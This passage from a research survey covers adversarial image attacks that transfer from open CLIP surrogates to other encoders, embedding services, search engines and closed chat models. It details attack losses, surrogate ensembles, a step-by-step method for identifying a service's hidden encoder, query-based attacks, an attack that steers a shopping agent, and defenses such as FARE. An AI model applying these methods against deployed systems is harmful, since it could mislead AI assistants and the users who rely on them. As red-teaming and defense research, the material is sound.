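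*Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) varied the shared data in a transfer attack, using small classifiers. The surrogate and the victim had the same ResNet architecture, and each was trained on half as many images as the full dataset contained. The two training sets shared 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of their images within the classes that both models were trained on. The attack used up to 1,000 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that budget is about 77/255, which would be plainly visible.

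| Dataset | Correlation between shared data and attack success |
|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 |

On CIFAR-10, attacks transferred less when the two models shared more training images, and Richards and colleagues have no explanation for this. Their experiment also varied how many classes the models shared, which made the results erratic. They then changed the attack to hide random subsets of the surrogate's labels and average the resulting perturbations. The modified attack's success on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet rose more steadily with the proportion of shared images, and the number of shared classes had little effect.

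Even the models with no training images in common learned from the same dataset, with the same kinds of photos and labels. The experiment therefore tests whether training on the very same images affects transfer. The non-robust-features account requires only similar training data, so strong transfer at 0% overlap would be consistent with it.

Inkawhich and colleagues compared OpenAI and LAION models, and the backbone seemed to matter more than the dataset. This comparison is also a weak test, because LAION filtered its data with an OpenAI model.

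### Architecture and model family

Hu and colleagues' results also suggest that architecture affects transfer, since both of their CLIP surrogates were trained on LAION data with the same objective. Adversarial images made with the ViT-B/16 did more damage to both CAT-Seg models, which use ViTs, while those made with the ConvNeXt-L did more damage to SED and FC-CLIP, which use convolutional encoders. The ConvNeXt-L's larger size could explain a general advantage, but not why the more effective surrogate changes with the victim's architecture.

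A matching architecture could make up for different training. Images from the ImageNet ConvNeXt-L left FC-CLIP's ResNet-50×64 version at 31.9, while images from the CLIP ViT-B/16 left it at 30.9. The surrogates' sizes may also have affected this result. ZSSeg and one other segmentation system were exceptions, since images from the ConvNeXt-L harmed them more even though they use ViT-B encoders.

The proxy-robustness experiments on OpenAI's four backbones varied only the architecture, and the victim models kept most of their accuracy. Shared data and a shared objective therefore don't guarantee transfer, at least with a plain attack.

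The attack in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* alters a product photo by up to 8/255 so that a shopping agent told to buy the cheapest item picks an expensive one instead. The paper's preliminary test from April 2026 is the widest comparison of model families. The attack's success rate fell from 82% on CLIP to 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT.

The 82% is the same as the attack's white-box success rate on an agent built on Qwen-VL, which was one of the attack's surrogates. The fall to 52% may therefore reflect the step from a white-box attack to a transfer attack as well as the change of encoder. A CLIP encoder not used in the attack would have been a better baseline.

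If each rate comes from the benchmark's 200 shopping scenarios, chance alone could also explain the seven-point gap between EVA-CLIP and SigLIP. All four encoders are vision transformers, so the families tested differ more in data, training and size than in architecture.

The image encoder seems to affect transfer more than the language model attached to it. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compared versions of LLaVA that had the same language model but different image encoders. Adversarial images transferred well between the CLIP-based encoders and between two AdvXL encoders, but poorly between the two families.

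### A full comparison on deepfake detectors

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) came closest to separating these factors, though its models detect faked faces and have no text encoder. It combined six backbones (three convolutional networks and three transformers), two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five sets of fake images to produce 60 detectors. Adversarial images made on each detector were tested against all the others, for 3,540 surrogate–victim pairs.

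Mamede and colleagues used a version of AutoAttack and a second attack, CW-EOT, both with a perturbation budget of 8/255. CW-EOT optimises over copies of the image with random rotation, shifting, scaling and noise, and is designed to push the image well past the decision boundary. An attack succeeded if the victim classified as real a fake it had previously detected. Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on their own surrogates.

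To isolate one factor, they sorted the pairs into groups *G* in which the other relevant factors were fixed. They then compared pairs that shared the factor with pairs that did not, and averaged the differences:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\Big(\overline{\mathrm{ASR}}_g^{\,\text{shared}} - \overline{\mathrm{ASR}}_g^{\,\text{not shared}}\Big)$$

| What the surrogate and victim share | Gain with AutoAttack | Gain with CW-EOT |
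|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 points | 13.5 points |
| Pretraining | 9.4 points | 21.3 points |
| Training data | 3.2 points | 19.0 points |
| Both convolutional or both transformers, with different backbones | 3.7 points | 7.1 points |

All eight gains were statistically significant, but their order depended on the attack. The backbone mattered most with AutoAttack, while pretraining and training data mattered most with CW-EOT. CW-EOT's random transformations may stop a perturbation from relying on details of one backbone, so more of its effect comes from patterns in the data. The two attacks also differ in other ways, such as how far they push images past the decision boundary.

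If CLIP models behave similarly, a study using plain PGD and one using random resizing could reach opposite conclusions about whether data or architecture matters more. The experiment by Mamede and colleagues also confounds data with objective, since ImageNet and face-recognition pretraining differ in both. They trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

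### If the attacker doesn't know the encoder

An attacker who doesn't know which encoder a system uses can reasonably start with a CLIP encoder, since these are common and Hu and colleagues damaged systems for four different tasks with images made on one of them. But any single encoder may be a poor match for the target. In the deepfake experiment, attacks succeeded only 7.2% of the time with AutoAttack and 19.5% with CW-EOT, averaged across surrogates.

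The rate was much higher, at 96.4%, when Mamede and colleagues counted an image as vulnerable if either attack succeeded on it with any surrogate. It was still 64.5% after they excluded surrogates with the victim's backbone and those whose training data included all of the victim's fake images. These rates are upper limits, because a real attacker would have to find out which version worked, for instance by submitting them all. An attacker with one attempt can instead use an ensemble attack with varied surrogates.

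Hiding the name of the encoder may not keep it secret. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, identified hidden encoders from a service's answers alone:

1. Choose ten ordinary photos.
2. For each candidate encoder, start from random noise and make five images per photo whose embeddings on that candidate match the photo's.
3. Send the photos and the synthetic images to the service, and measure how similar its answers are.
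4. If exactly one candidate's score is more than 1.7 standard deviations above the average, conclude that the service uses that encoder.

The synthetic images look nothing like the photos, and their embeddings normally match those of the photos only on the encoder that the attacker made them for. In tests on LLaVA and on image classifiers with six candidate encoders, including CLIP ViT-L/14, the method identified the encoder in most cases and never misidentified it.

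The estimated cost was at most $100 per candidate, assuming that the attacker can reach the candidates only through a paid interface and needs about a million queries to each. Gradients would make this step much cheaper for encoders with public weights. The service itself receives only about 50 synthetic images per candidate. The method is not a pure transfer attack, because it uses the service's answers, but an attacker who identifies the service's encoder can then use it as the surrogate.

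### If the operator fine-tunes the encoder

An operator can also change the encoder by fine-tuning it. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 21 public image models into 352 classifiers and ran about 20,000 transfer comparisons. None of the public models was a CLIP model, though several were trained with contrastive methods.

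When the operator trained only new final layers, attacks made on other models tuned from the same public model succeeded almost as often as white-box attacks. Training all the weights made these attacks much less effective. Arakelyan and colleagues report that a simpler attack, which used the untargeted embedding loss on the untuned public model, worked well in both cases.

They conclude that knowing the public weights is at least as useful to an attacker as knowing everything about the tuning except the weights. They also report that their attack beats strong query-based attacks, but this comparison is less informative than the one with white-box attacks because the rival attack could make only ten queries per image.

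Mamede and colleagues also found that pretraining still affected transfer after they had trained the models for a new task, deepfake detection. An operator who fine-tunes a public CLIP encoder should therefore test it with adversarial images made on the original encoder and on several unrelated surrogates. A low success rate from one surrogate may only mean that the surrogate was a poor match for the target.

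### The missing experiment

No study appears to have isolated the effect of shared training data on transfer between CLIP models. Such an experiment could go as follows:

1. Take a large collection of image–caption pairs and remove near-duplicates. Don't use a CLIP model to select the pairs, because a common filter would make the datasets more alike.
2. Draw a reference training set, then four others of the same size that share 0, 25, 50 or 75% of its pairs. Add a set from a different source.
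3. Train the same backbone on each set with the same recipe, several times from different random starting weights.
4. Make adversarial images on every model and test them on all the others, using at least two kinds of attack and several budgets.
5. Repeat the process with a second backbone, and with SigLIP's loss in place of CLIP's.

Six training sets, two backbones, two losses and three runs of each combination would give 72 models, compared with 60 in the deepfake study. Training would take most of the compute, since each model needs only one set of adversarial images per attack and perturbation budget. Richards and colleagues used about 310 GPU-hours to train their CIFAR-100 models and estimated that the same study on ImageNet would take about 40,000. Small CLIP models would need less compute, and ViT-B/32 checkpoints trained on as few as 1.4 million pairs already exist.

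The repeated runs are necessary because chance differences between models can look like an effect of the data. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared two surrogates that differed only in their random starting weights and found noticeable differences in how well their images transferred to 100 victims.

The choice of attack matters too. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) reports that the blank-image patterns transferred between two CLIP backbones only 1.1% of the time. They transferred 0.6% of the time from CLIP to DINOv3, which has the same ViT-B/16 backbone but was trained without captions. These rates are too close to zero to tell which difference between the models matters more.

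*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found that attack success correlated strongly with the smoothness of the surrogate and with the similarity of its gradients to the victim's. Measuring both in CLIP models would show whether shared training data makes their gradients more alike or only produces smoother surrogates.

Under the non-robust-features account, similar training data is enough for transfer. If so, changing the percentage of shared pairs should make little difference, while changing the data source should reduce transfer. If transfer instead rose steadily with the percentage of shared pairs, the models would have to share weaknesses that come from particular images.

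Researchers could run a rougher version with existing checkpoints. The models that Huang and colleagues list for X-Transfer include ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 encoders trained on LAION-400M, LAION-2B and DataComp data. Two LAION-2B checkpoints of ViT-B/32 could serve as a baseline for models that share both data and backbone. But the training recipes differ, since the checkpoint names indicate that one of these LAION-2B models processed 34 billion training samples, while the DataComp ViT-B/32 processed 13 billion.

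## Tests on commercial and closed systems

Researchers who test a commercial system usually know neither its architecture nor its training data, so they can't separate their effects as the deepfake study did. They can only submit images and read the output, which is numbers from an embedding service, similar pictures from a search engine, or text from a chat model.

### Embedding services

Some companies sell access to an embedding model. The customer sends images and captions, receives their embeddings, and can build a zero-shot classifier by comparing them. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) attacked one such service, Amazon's Titan. They first tried their method on ImageBind and AudioCLIP, two open models that extend CLIP to sound. ImageBind builds on a ViT version of CLIP, and AudioCLIP builds on a ResNet-50 version.

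The targeted attack paired each of 100 ImageNet photos with a random label and used 300 PGD steps at 16/255 to move the photo's embedding towards that label. The surrogates were a ViT and a ResNet-50 from OpenCLIP. The table gives the share of images to which the victim assigned the target label.

| Surrogate | ImageBind (ViT) | AudioCLIP (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT | 100% | 1% |
| OpenCLIP ResNet-50 | 0% | 88% |
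| Both | 100% | 90% |

With one surrogate, the attack transferred between models with the same architecture but almost never between models with different ones. With both surrogates, the same image fooled both victims. But each victim is derived from the same kind of CLIP model as one of the surrogates, so attacking both surrogates came close to attacking the victims directly. The result doesn't show that two surrogates are enough to fool a third, unrelated model.

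The AudioCLIP figures also come from a partly trained checkpoint that was probably still close to CLIP. The images did not transfer to the fully fine-tuned version. Arakelyan and colleagues similarly found that attacks weaken once an operator has trained all of a public model's weights.

Titan was a harder test because Amazon hasn't disclosed how it works. Only 3% of the images made on the two surrogates worked on Titan directly. The paper's main result for Titan, a 42% success rate, comes from a hybrid attack that also queries the service:

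1. Make an adversarial image on the two OpenCLIP surrogates.
2. Change it slightly at random, within the budget, and send it to Titan.
3. Keep the change if Titan's embedding moves towards the target caption and away from the captions for other labels.
4. Repeat until Titan's nearest caption is the target, or until the attack has used 100,000 queries.

The hybrid attack on Titan succeeded on 42% of the images and took about 18,000 queries per image on average, which cost about $1.08 at Amazon's price at the time. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same search from the unaltered photos, without any surrogate, it succeeded on 30% and took about 21,000 queries. Most of the success therefore came from the queries, and the surrogates mainly supplied a better starting point. The test had only 50 images, so the gap between 30% and 42% is six images.

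Zhang and colleagues conjecture either that Titan is partly based on CLIP or that their hybrid attack also works on unrelated models. A direct transfer rate of 3% is weak evidence of a link to CLIP.

### One perturbation for search engines and chat models

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* tested closed services without sending any trial queries. Its attack, UnivIntruder, makes a single universal perturbation on LAION's ViT-B/32, and the attacker describes the target in words. The attack compares changes in embeddings instead of the embeddings themselves:

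$$D_x = f_I(x+\delta) - f_I(x), \qquad D_c = f_T(t_c) - f_T(t_y)$$

Here *t_y* is the photo's true caption and *t_c* is the caption for some other label *c*. The attack tries to make the change in the image point in the same direction as the change from the true caption to the target caption, and to make it match the target better than any other label. It minimises

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(D_x, D_{t^*})}}{e^{\cos(D_x, D_{t^*})} + \sum_{c} e^{\cos(D_x, D_c)}}$$

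where *t\** is the target and the sum runs over the other labels. The subtraction removes anything that the clean and altered images share, such as a blue tint across the whole set. It should also cancel much of the modality gap, since it compares a difference between two images with a difference between two captions.

At each step, the attack also randomly rotates, shifts, rescales or flips the altered images and hides three random rectangles. These transformations were the most important component in tests on ImageNet classifiers with a perturbation limit of 32/255. The average success rate on ResNets was 78% with the full attack, 20% without the competing labels and 2% without the random transformations.

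For the commercial test, the researchers added a 16/255 perturbation targeting "hen" to 100 ImageNet photos and submitted them by hand. The success rate was 53% on Google's image search, 84% on Baidu, and 68% and 79% on the Chinese shopping sites Taobao and JD. Four earlier attacks averaged between 7% and 13% across these services and three chat models.

These rates depend on generous scoring. A search counted as a success if it returned hens, objects that looked like hens, or things from a similar domain. Hens alone made up more than 40% of the results on every service, which is still high for one fixed pattern. However, "hen" was the only target tested, and Liu and colleagues found that success on chat models varied greatly between targets.

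The chat models had to say concisely what was in each picture. The table divides up their answers.

| Answer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the hen | 52% | 34% | 16% |
| The hen and the original object | 28% | 30% | 38% |
| Both, with the hen recognised as an artificial layer | 0% | 10% | 24% |
| Something else | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Only the original object | 16% | 20% | 18% |

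The paper counts the first two rows as successes, which gives success rates of 80% for Claude, 64% for GPT-4 and 54% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o named the original object in 80% of its answers. The attack often added a hen to GPT-4o's description but usually failed to hide the original object.

The same perturbation can also serve as a starting point for a query-based attack. Starting from it reduced the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350 on an ImageNet ResNet-50, but by only about 14% on Titan. This difference would be expected if a surrogate helps a query-based attack mainly when adversarial images made on it already transfer well.

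### Chat models in 2026

By 2026, most tests on closed systems followed the method of the M-Attack study, in which a language model rates how closely the victim model's description of the altered photo matches its description of the target picture. Two studies from May 2026 each used 1,000 pairs of pictures, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 300 steps, and counted a rating above 0.5 as a success.

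Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used three CLIP surrogates (ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and LAION's ViT-g/14). Their method, FRA-Attack, makes two additions. The first concerns the embeddings of an image's patches, *e*₀ to *e*_{P−1}, which the attack converts into frequencies:

$$F_k = \sum_{n=0}^{P-1} e_n \cos\Big[\frac{\pi}{P}\Big(n+\tfrac{1}{2}\Big)k\Big]$$

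*F*₀ is *P* times the average patch, so it mostly repeats what the embedding of the whole image already contains. At higher values of *k*, anything that all the patches share cancels out and only their differences remain. The attack selects the ten strongest of these higher components in each image and moves the adversarial image's set towards the target's, while also matching the embeddings of the whole images.

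The second addition filters the gradient with respect to the pixels. The attack converts the gradient into frequencies, multiplies each one by

$$\phi(d) = (1-d)^{1.5}$$

and converts it back. Here *d* runs from 0 for the coarsest pattern to 1 for the finest. A pattern at *d* = 0.1 keeps 85% of its strength, and one at *d* = 0.5 keeps 35%. Yuan and colleagues reason that the fine detail in a gradient is mostly specific to the surrogate.

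The evidence for this filter is mixed. Removing it lowered the success rate on GPT-5.4 from 44.5% to 39.0% and on Claude Opus 4.6 from 76.8% to 72.7%, but raised the rate on Gemini 3 Flash from 50.8% to 53.1%. The exponent of 1.5 did best in a test on six models, five of which were also among the main victims. In that test, an exponent of 2.0 did about as well as no filter, and 0.5 did worse.

The other May study, by Wang and colleagues, tested PRAF-Attack with its five surrogates (three CLIP models, DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B). The method starts with a coarse version of the target and, in each intermediate layer it matches, uses only the 60% of patches that already resemble the target's most closely.

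The intermediate layers mattered most on GPT-5.4, the hardest model to attack. On 100 pairs, removing the attack's layer selection lowered its success rate from 69% to 36% on GPT-5.4, but only from 94% to 90% on LLaVA. This agrees with *One Attack to Fool Them All*, which argues that earlier attacks overfit to their surrogates because they match only the final layer.

The table gives success rates on closed models, from the hardest to the easiest in each study. M-Attack used the same three CLIP surrogates in both studies.

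| Study | Victim | M-Attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRA-Attack | GPT-5.4 | 23.4% | 44.5% |
| FRA-Attack | GPT-5.2 | 24.0% | 46.9% |
| FRA-Attack | Gemini 3 Flash | 26.8% | 50.8% |
| FRA-Attack | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.9% | 67.4% |
| FRA-Attack | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.1% | 72.9% |
| FRA-Attack | Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.2% | 76.8% |
| PRAF-Attack | GPT-5.4 | 23.0% | 60.8% |
| PRAF-Attack | Claude 4.6 | 44.2% | 69.2% |
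| PRAF-Attack | Gemini 3.1 | 27.9% | 70.2% |
| PRAF-Attack | Claude 4.7 | 52.7% | 76.5% |
| PRAF-Attack | Gemini 2.5 | 44.2% | 81.3% |
| PRAF-Attack | GPT-4o | 68.1% | 92.5% |

FRA-Attack's 15 victims also include versions of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning. Reasoning changed the success rate by less than three percentage points on each. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts the model's perception before any reasoning starts. The other six victims were open models, and they included both the lowest success rate (28.0% on Gemma 3 27B) and the highest (87.1% on GLM-4.6V). PRAF-Attack's success rates on its six open victims were between 85.9% and 90.2%.

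M-Attack's results on GPT-5.4 differ by less than half a point between the two studies, even though one asked for any description and the other for a single sentence of at most 20 words. This suggests that the measurement is reliable and that the new attacks can be roughly compared across the studies. PRAF-Attack did clearly better on GPT-5.4, while FRA-Attack, using fewer surrogates, did slightly better on the Claude 4.6 models.

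The two studies' results differ, however, for AdvDiffVLM, which uses an image generator to make its adversarial images. It succeeded 30.4% of the time on Claude 4.6 in Wang and colleagues' study and at most 1% of the time in Yuan and colleagues'. This may be because Yuan and colleagues held every attack to a budget of 16/255, while Wang and colleagues let AdvDiffVLM follow its own procedure, which left visible flaws in the pictures.

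PRAF-Attack uses two more surrogates than M-Attack, and these explain a little over a third of its lead on the open victim models. When Wang and colleagues gave M-Attack the same five surrogates, its average success rate on those models rose from 56% to 68%, compared with 88% for PRAF-Attack. The largest gain, 23 points, was on InternVL3-78B, a bigger version of one of the added surrogates. On the five other models, including the later InternVL3.5, the gain was between 7 and 12 points.

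FRA-Attack's success depended heavily on the number of surrogate models. With ViT-B/16 alone, it succeeded 6% of the time on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% on Gemini 3 Flash. The perturbation budget mattered about as much. With all three surrogates, the average success rate across these target models was 4% at 4/255, 28% at 8/255, 60% at 16/255 and 80% at 32/255. An attacker who needed the changes to stay hard to see would therefore succeed much less often than the main results suggest.

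In October 2026, Jia, Qin and colleagues extended the earlier FOA-Attack to IAU-FOA in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. FOA-Attack groups the patches of each picture into clusters and forces every cluster to match across the two pictures, even those with no good counterpart. IAU-FOA relaxes this rule for clusters that match poorly. At each step it also varies the brightness and colour balance of the adversarial image to imitate different lighting. Random colour changes worked poorly as a substitute for crops in the M-Attack study, but IAU-FOA combines them with spatial changes. Jia and colleagues report that it consistently outperformed earlier transfer attacks on open and closed chat models.

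Models newer than those in the May studies are also vulnerable. In the tests described earlier, M-Attack-V2 succeeded more than half the time against the GPT-6 generation. OpenAI's recent models were the hardest closed models to attack in those tests, as GPT-5.4 was in both May studies.

Nearly all these tests went through programming interfaces. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) instead gives examples from the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three described an altered image of a panda as a dog, and an altered image of a pizza in terms of elephants. When an image of a bird was altered to resemble scissors to the models, their descriptions only shifted towards metallic or scissor-like features. These selected examples can't give a success rate, but they show that altered images can still mislead the models after an ordinary upload.

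### What a similarity score counts as success

A rating above a threshold is less precise than it sounds. Both May studies define the scale for the judge roughly as follows.

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | different subjects |
| 0.3–0.5 | same general theme, different descriptions |
| 0.5–0.7 | same subject, but a different perspective or missing details |
| 0.7–0.8 | same subject and core meaning |
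| 0.8–0.9 | same subject, closely related descriptions |
| 1.0 | nearly identical meaning |

Suppose the target picture shows a brown dog catching a frisbee in a park. The description "an animal outdoors" might score 0.4, and "a dog lying on a sofa" might score 0.6. The first would pass the threshold of 0.3 in the original M-Attack study, and the second would pass the threshold of 0.5 in the newer studies. The judge is also instructed not to penalise extra information unless it contradicts the target, so a description that mentions both the original object and the target could score well. GPT-4o often gave such answers in the UnivIntruder test.

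Both May studies report what happens at stricter thresholds.

| Attack and victim | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, GPT-5.4 | – | 23.0% | 6.5% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| M-Attack, GPT-4o | – | 68.1% | 38.3% | 22.4% | 6.4% |
| PRAF-Attack, GPT-5.4 | – | 60.8% | 31.8% | 17.7% | 3.0% |
| PRAF-Attack, GPT-4o | – | 92.5% | 73.7% | 54.3% | 20.6% |
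| FRA-Attack, GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | – | 3.8% |
| FRA-Attack, Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | – | 12.1% |

The M-Attack rows are from Wang and colleagues, who measured success rates of 2% to 22% across all six closed models at a threshold of 0.8. At a threshold of 0.3, Yuan and colleagues measured 55% for M-Attack on GPT-5.4. Papers that use different thresholds could therefore report very different success rates for the same attack on the same model.

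Many successes are also borderline. Raising the success threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 eliminates a third of PRAF-Attack's successes on GPT-5.4 and more than half of M-Attack's.

The strictest threshold may miss successful attacks, because two accurate descriptions of the same photo often differ. Even if a model fully mistook the altered photo for the target, its description might include different details and score only 0.8. Rating two descriptions of the same unaltered photo would provide a useful reference. Without one, 0.7 seems the most reasonable single threshold, because the judge's instructions require the same subject and core meaning for that score. At that threshold, the best attack in these two studies succeeded on GPT-5.4 about a third of the time.

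Changing the threshold affects the rates more than it affects comparisons between attacks. PRAF-Attack led on every closed model at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. FRA-Attack's lead over M-Attack-V2 was less consistent. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it led by 1.5 points at a threshold of 0.5 but trailed by 3.1 points at 0.7.

Counting keywords doesn't rely on the judge's sense of similarity. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o extract up to three nouns from each target's description, then looked for them in the victim model's description of the altered photo. For GPT-5.4, 73% of descriptions contained at least one of these nouns and 20% contained all of them. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 92% and 28%. So the attack often conveyed the target's main object but seldom the whole scene.

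A low threshold could also pass descriptions that match by chance. This isn't a serious concern at 0.5 for most models, because four weak attacks in Yuan and colleagues' study scored only 0–2% on 11 of the 12 victim models they were tested on. On the other, Gemma 3, they scored 9–16%. They also passed the 0.9 threshold 4–10% of the time on Gemma, but never on any other victim. Perhaps Gemma sometimes gave similar generic descriptions of both pictures. Whatever the cause, part of FRA-Attack's 28% on Gemma probably has nothing to do with the perturbation, so even the lowest figure in the study may be too high.

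Ren and colleagues tested chat models by sending them image–caption pairs altered using ALBEF and asking whether the picture and caption matched. They counted a "no" as a successful attack. Three earlier attacks all scored between 90% and 91% on one version of LLaVA, which suggests that it rejected most pairs regardless of the attack. These attacks also replace a word in the caption, so the test counts a "no" as a success even when it is correct because the new word doesn't fit the picture.

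### The hidden encoder, preprocessing and model updates

A high success rate does not establish that a service uses CLIP, because in earlier experiments images made on CLIP models also fooled SWAG and, less often, DINOv2. FRA-Attack's open victim models included some with SigLIP encoders and some with AIMv2, an encoder from outside the CLIP family, and its success rate was at least 57% on every open model except Gemma. A success rate above 70% on Claude is therefore compatible with several kinds of encoder. A low rate is just as ambiguous, because the encoder may be unrelated to the surrogates, or it may be closely related but receive images only after a processing step that damages the perturbation.

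Such processing can greatly affect success rates. Yuan and colleagues altered their finished images in three ways before sending them to closed models. The table gives the success rates on 100 pairs.

| Processing before upload | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 82% | 55% |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 48% | 80% | 55% |
| Crop to 90%, then enlarge | 59% | 83% | 63% |
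| Slight blur | 3% | 29% | 22% |

Even though the blur was mild, with each pixel keeping about 62% of its own value and taking the rest from its neighbours, it nearly eliminated the attack on GPT-5.4. Cropping seems to have helped the attack. Each service presumably resizes or re-encodes images differently before they reach the encoder, and it is hard to predict from these results whether that weakens or strengthens an attack. GPT-5.4's greater resistance could come from its encoder, from how OpenAI prepares images, or from both.

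JPEG compression weakened attacks more in other tests. On four open chat models, it lowered PRAF-Attack's average success rate from 89% to 70% and M-Attack's from 61% to 41%. DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and uses an image generator to remove it, lowered these rates to 43% and 14%. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, compression reduced the success rate of white-box images from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and 27% on AudioCLIP. When they included an approximation of JPEG in the attack, the new images succeeded 88% and 94% of the time after compression. An attacker who knows how a service preprocesses images can often adapt to it, so an attack's failure because of preprocessing is weak evidence that the service is safe.

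Model updates are another reason for caution. The best evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested the same 1,000 pairs on two versions from each company. PRAF-Attack's success rate fell from 92.5% on GPT-4o to 60.8% on GPT-5.4 and from 81.3% on Gemini 2.5 to 70.2% on Gemini 3.1, but it rose from 69.2% on Claude 4.6 to 76.5% on Claude 4.7. M-Attack's success rate also fell on the GPT and Gemini models and rose on Claude, so the pattern isn't limited to one attack. Ren and colleagues likewise found the small GPT-5 models more resistant to attack than the small GPT-4.1 models.

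Updates can therefore raise or lower the risk, so a test on one version doesn't reliably predict the risk in the next. OpenAI and Google don't publish what they changed, so researchers can't tell from these tests whether the companies improved their encoders, changed their preprocessing or trained their models to describe odd-looking pictures differently. To find out how long an attack keeps working, researchers would need to keep the altered images and resubmit them after each update, with the same prompt and judge.

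## Transfer to and among adversarially trained encoders

An operator can try to defend against adversarial images by adversarially training the encoder. At each training step, PGD searches for the most damaging perturbation within the budget, and the optimiser then changes the weights to bring the model's output on the perturbed image closer to the right one. Most recipes for CLIP start from a released checkpoint and fine-tune only its image encoder. TeCoA and FARE are the two that researchers test most often for transfer.

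### TeCoA and FARE

TeCoA, which Chengzhi Mao and colleagues introduced, is supervised. It uses ImageNet photos and a caption *t_k* for each class, and trains the encoder to keep every perturbed photo *z* close to the right caption:

$$\min_{f_I} \sum_i \; \max_{\lVert z - x_i\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; -\log \frac{e^{\cos(f_I(z),\, f_T(t_{y_i}))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(f_I(z),\, f_T(t_k))}}$$

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), the original TeCoA used a budget of 1/255, two PGD steps and ten epochs. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports better results with ten steps and two epochs. The number after the name is the training budget in units of 1/255, so TeCoA-2 was trained at 2/255.

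Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses in TeCoA. Its loss uses only ImageNet's captions, so training can distort the embeddings of anything outside ImageNet. The loss also uses cosine similarity, which ignores an embedding's length, so training can change that length freely. This doesn't matter for zero-shot classification, but chat models such as LLaVA use the embedding without normalizing its length.

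Their own method, FARE, uses no labels or captions. It compares the encoder with a frozen copy of the original, *f_orig*, and minimises

$$\max_{\lVert z - x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \lVert f_I(z) - f_{\text{orig}}(x) \rVert_2^2$$

The fine-tuning loss measures how far the new encoder's embedding of a perturbed image is from the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. If this loss is small, clean images also stay close to their old embeddings, so an operator can put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining the rest. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if a clean image's embedding moves by 5% of its original length, its cosine similarity to any caption changes by at most 0.1. This bound is loose because a matching caption may have a similarity of only about 0.3. The fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP.

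The table gives the cost for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, as accuracy in percent. The attacks are white-box.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | 13 other datasets, clean | The same 13 at 2/255 | The same 13 at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA-2 | 80.2 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE-2 | 74.2 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA-4 | 75.2 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE-4 | 70.4 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

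TeCoA-2's accuracy rose on ImageNet because it was trained on the labels, but fell by an average of 13 points on other datasets, compared with 6 for FARE-2. The losses varied widely between tasks. FARE-2 lost only two points on OxfordPets but fell from 62.6% to 25.4% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite photos. Inside LLaVA, the average score on four captioning and question-answering tasks fell from 76.2 to 71.1 with FARE-2 and to 61.6 with TeCoA-2.

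Newer training methods have somewhat reduced the loss of accuracy. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports average clean accuracy 2.5% above FARE's. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) attributes the losses to fine-tuning on ImageNet alone and instead trains adversarially on more diverse data. Its model, ΔCLIP, was almost seven times as accurate as FARE-4 on attacked photos of cars.

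### Attacks made on ordinary CLIP

Hardened encoders are very resistant to adversarial images made on ordinary CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues perturbed COCO photos by up to 4/255 to fool OpenFlamingo, a chat model with the original CLIP encoder, then showed them to LLaVA. With the original encoder, LLaVA's caption score was 25.5, compared with 115.5 on unaltered photos. With the hardened encoders FARE-2 and TeCoA-2, it was 115.9 and 102.5. Both scores are slightly higher than on unaltered photos, presumably because the unaltered scores come from the full dataset and the others from 500 images.

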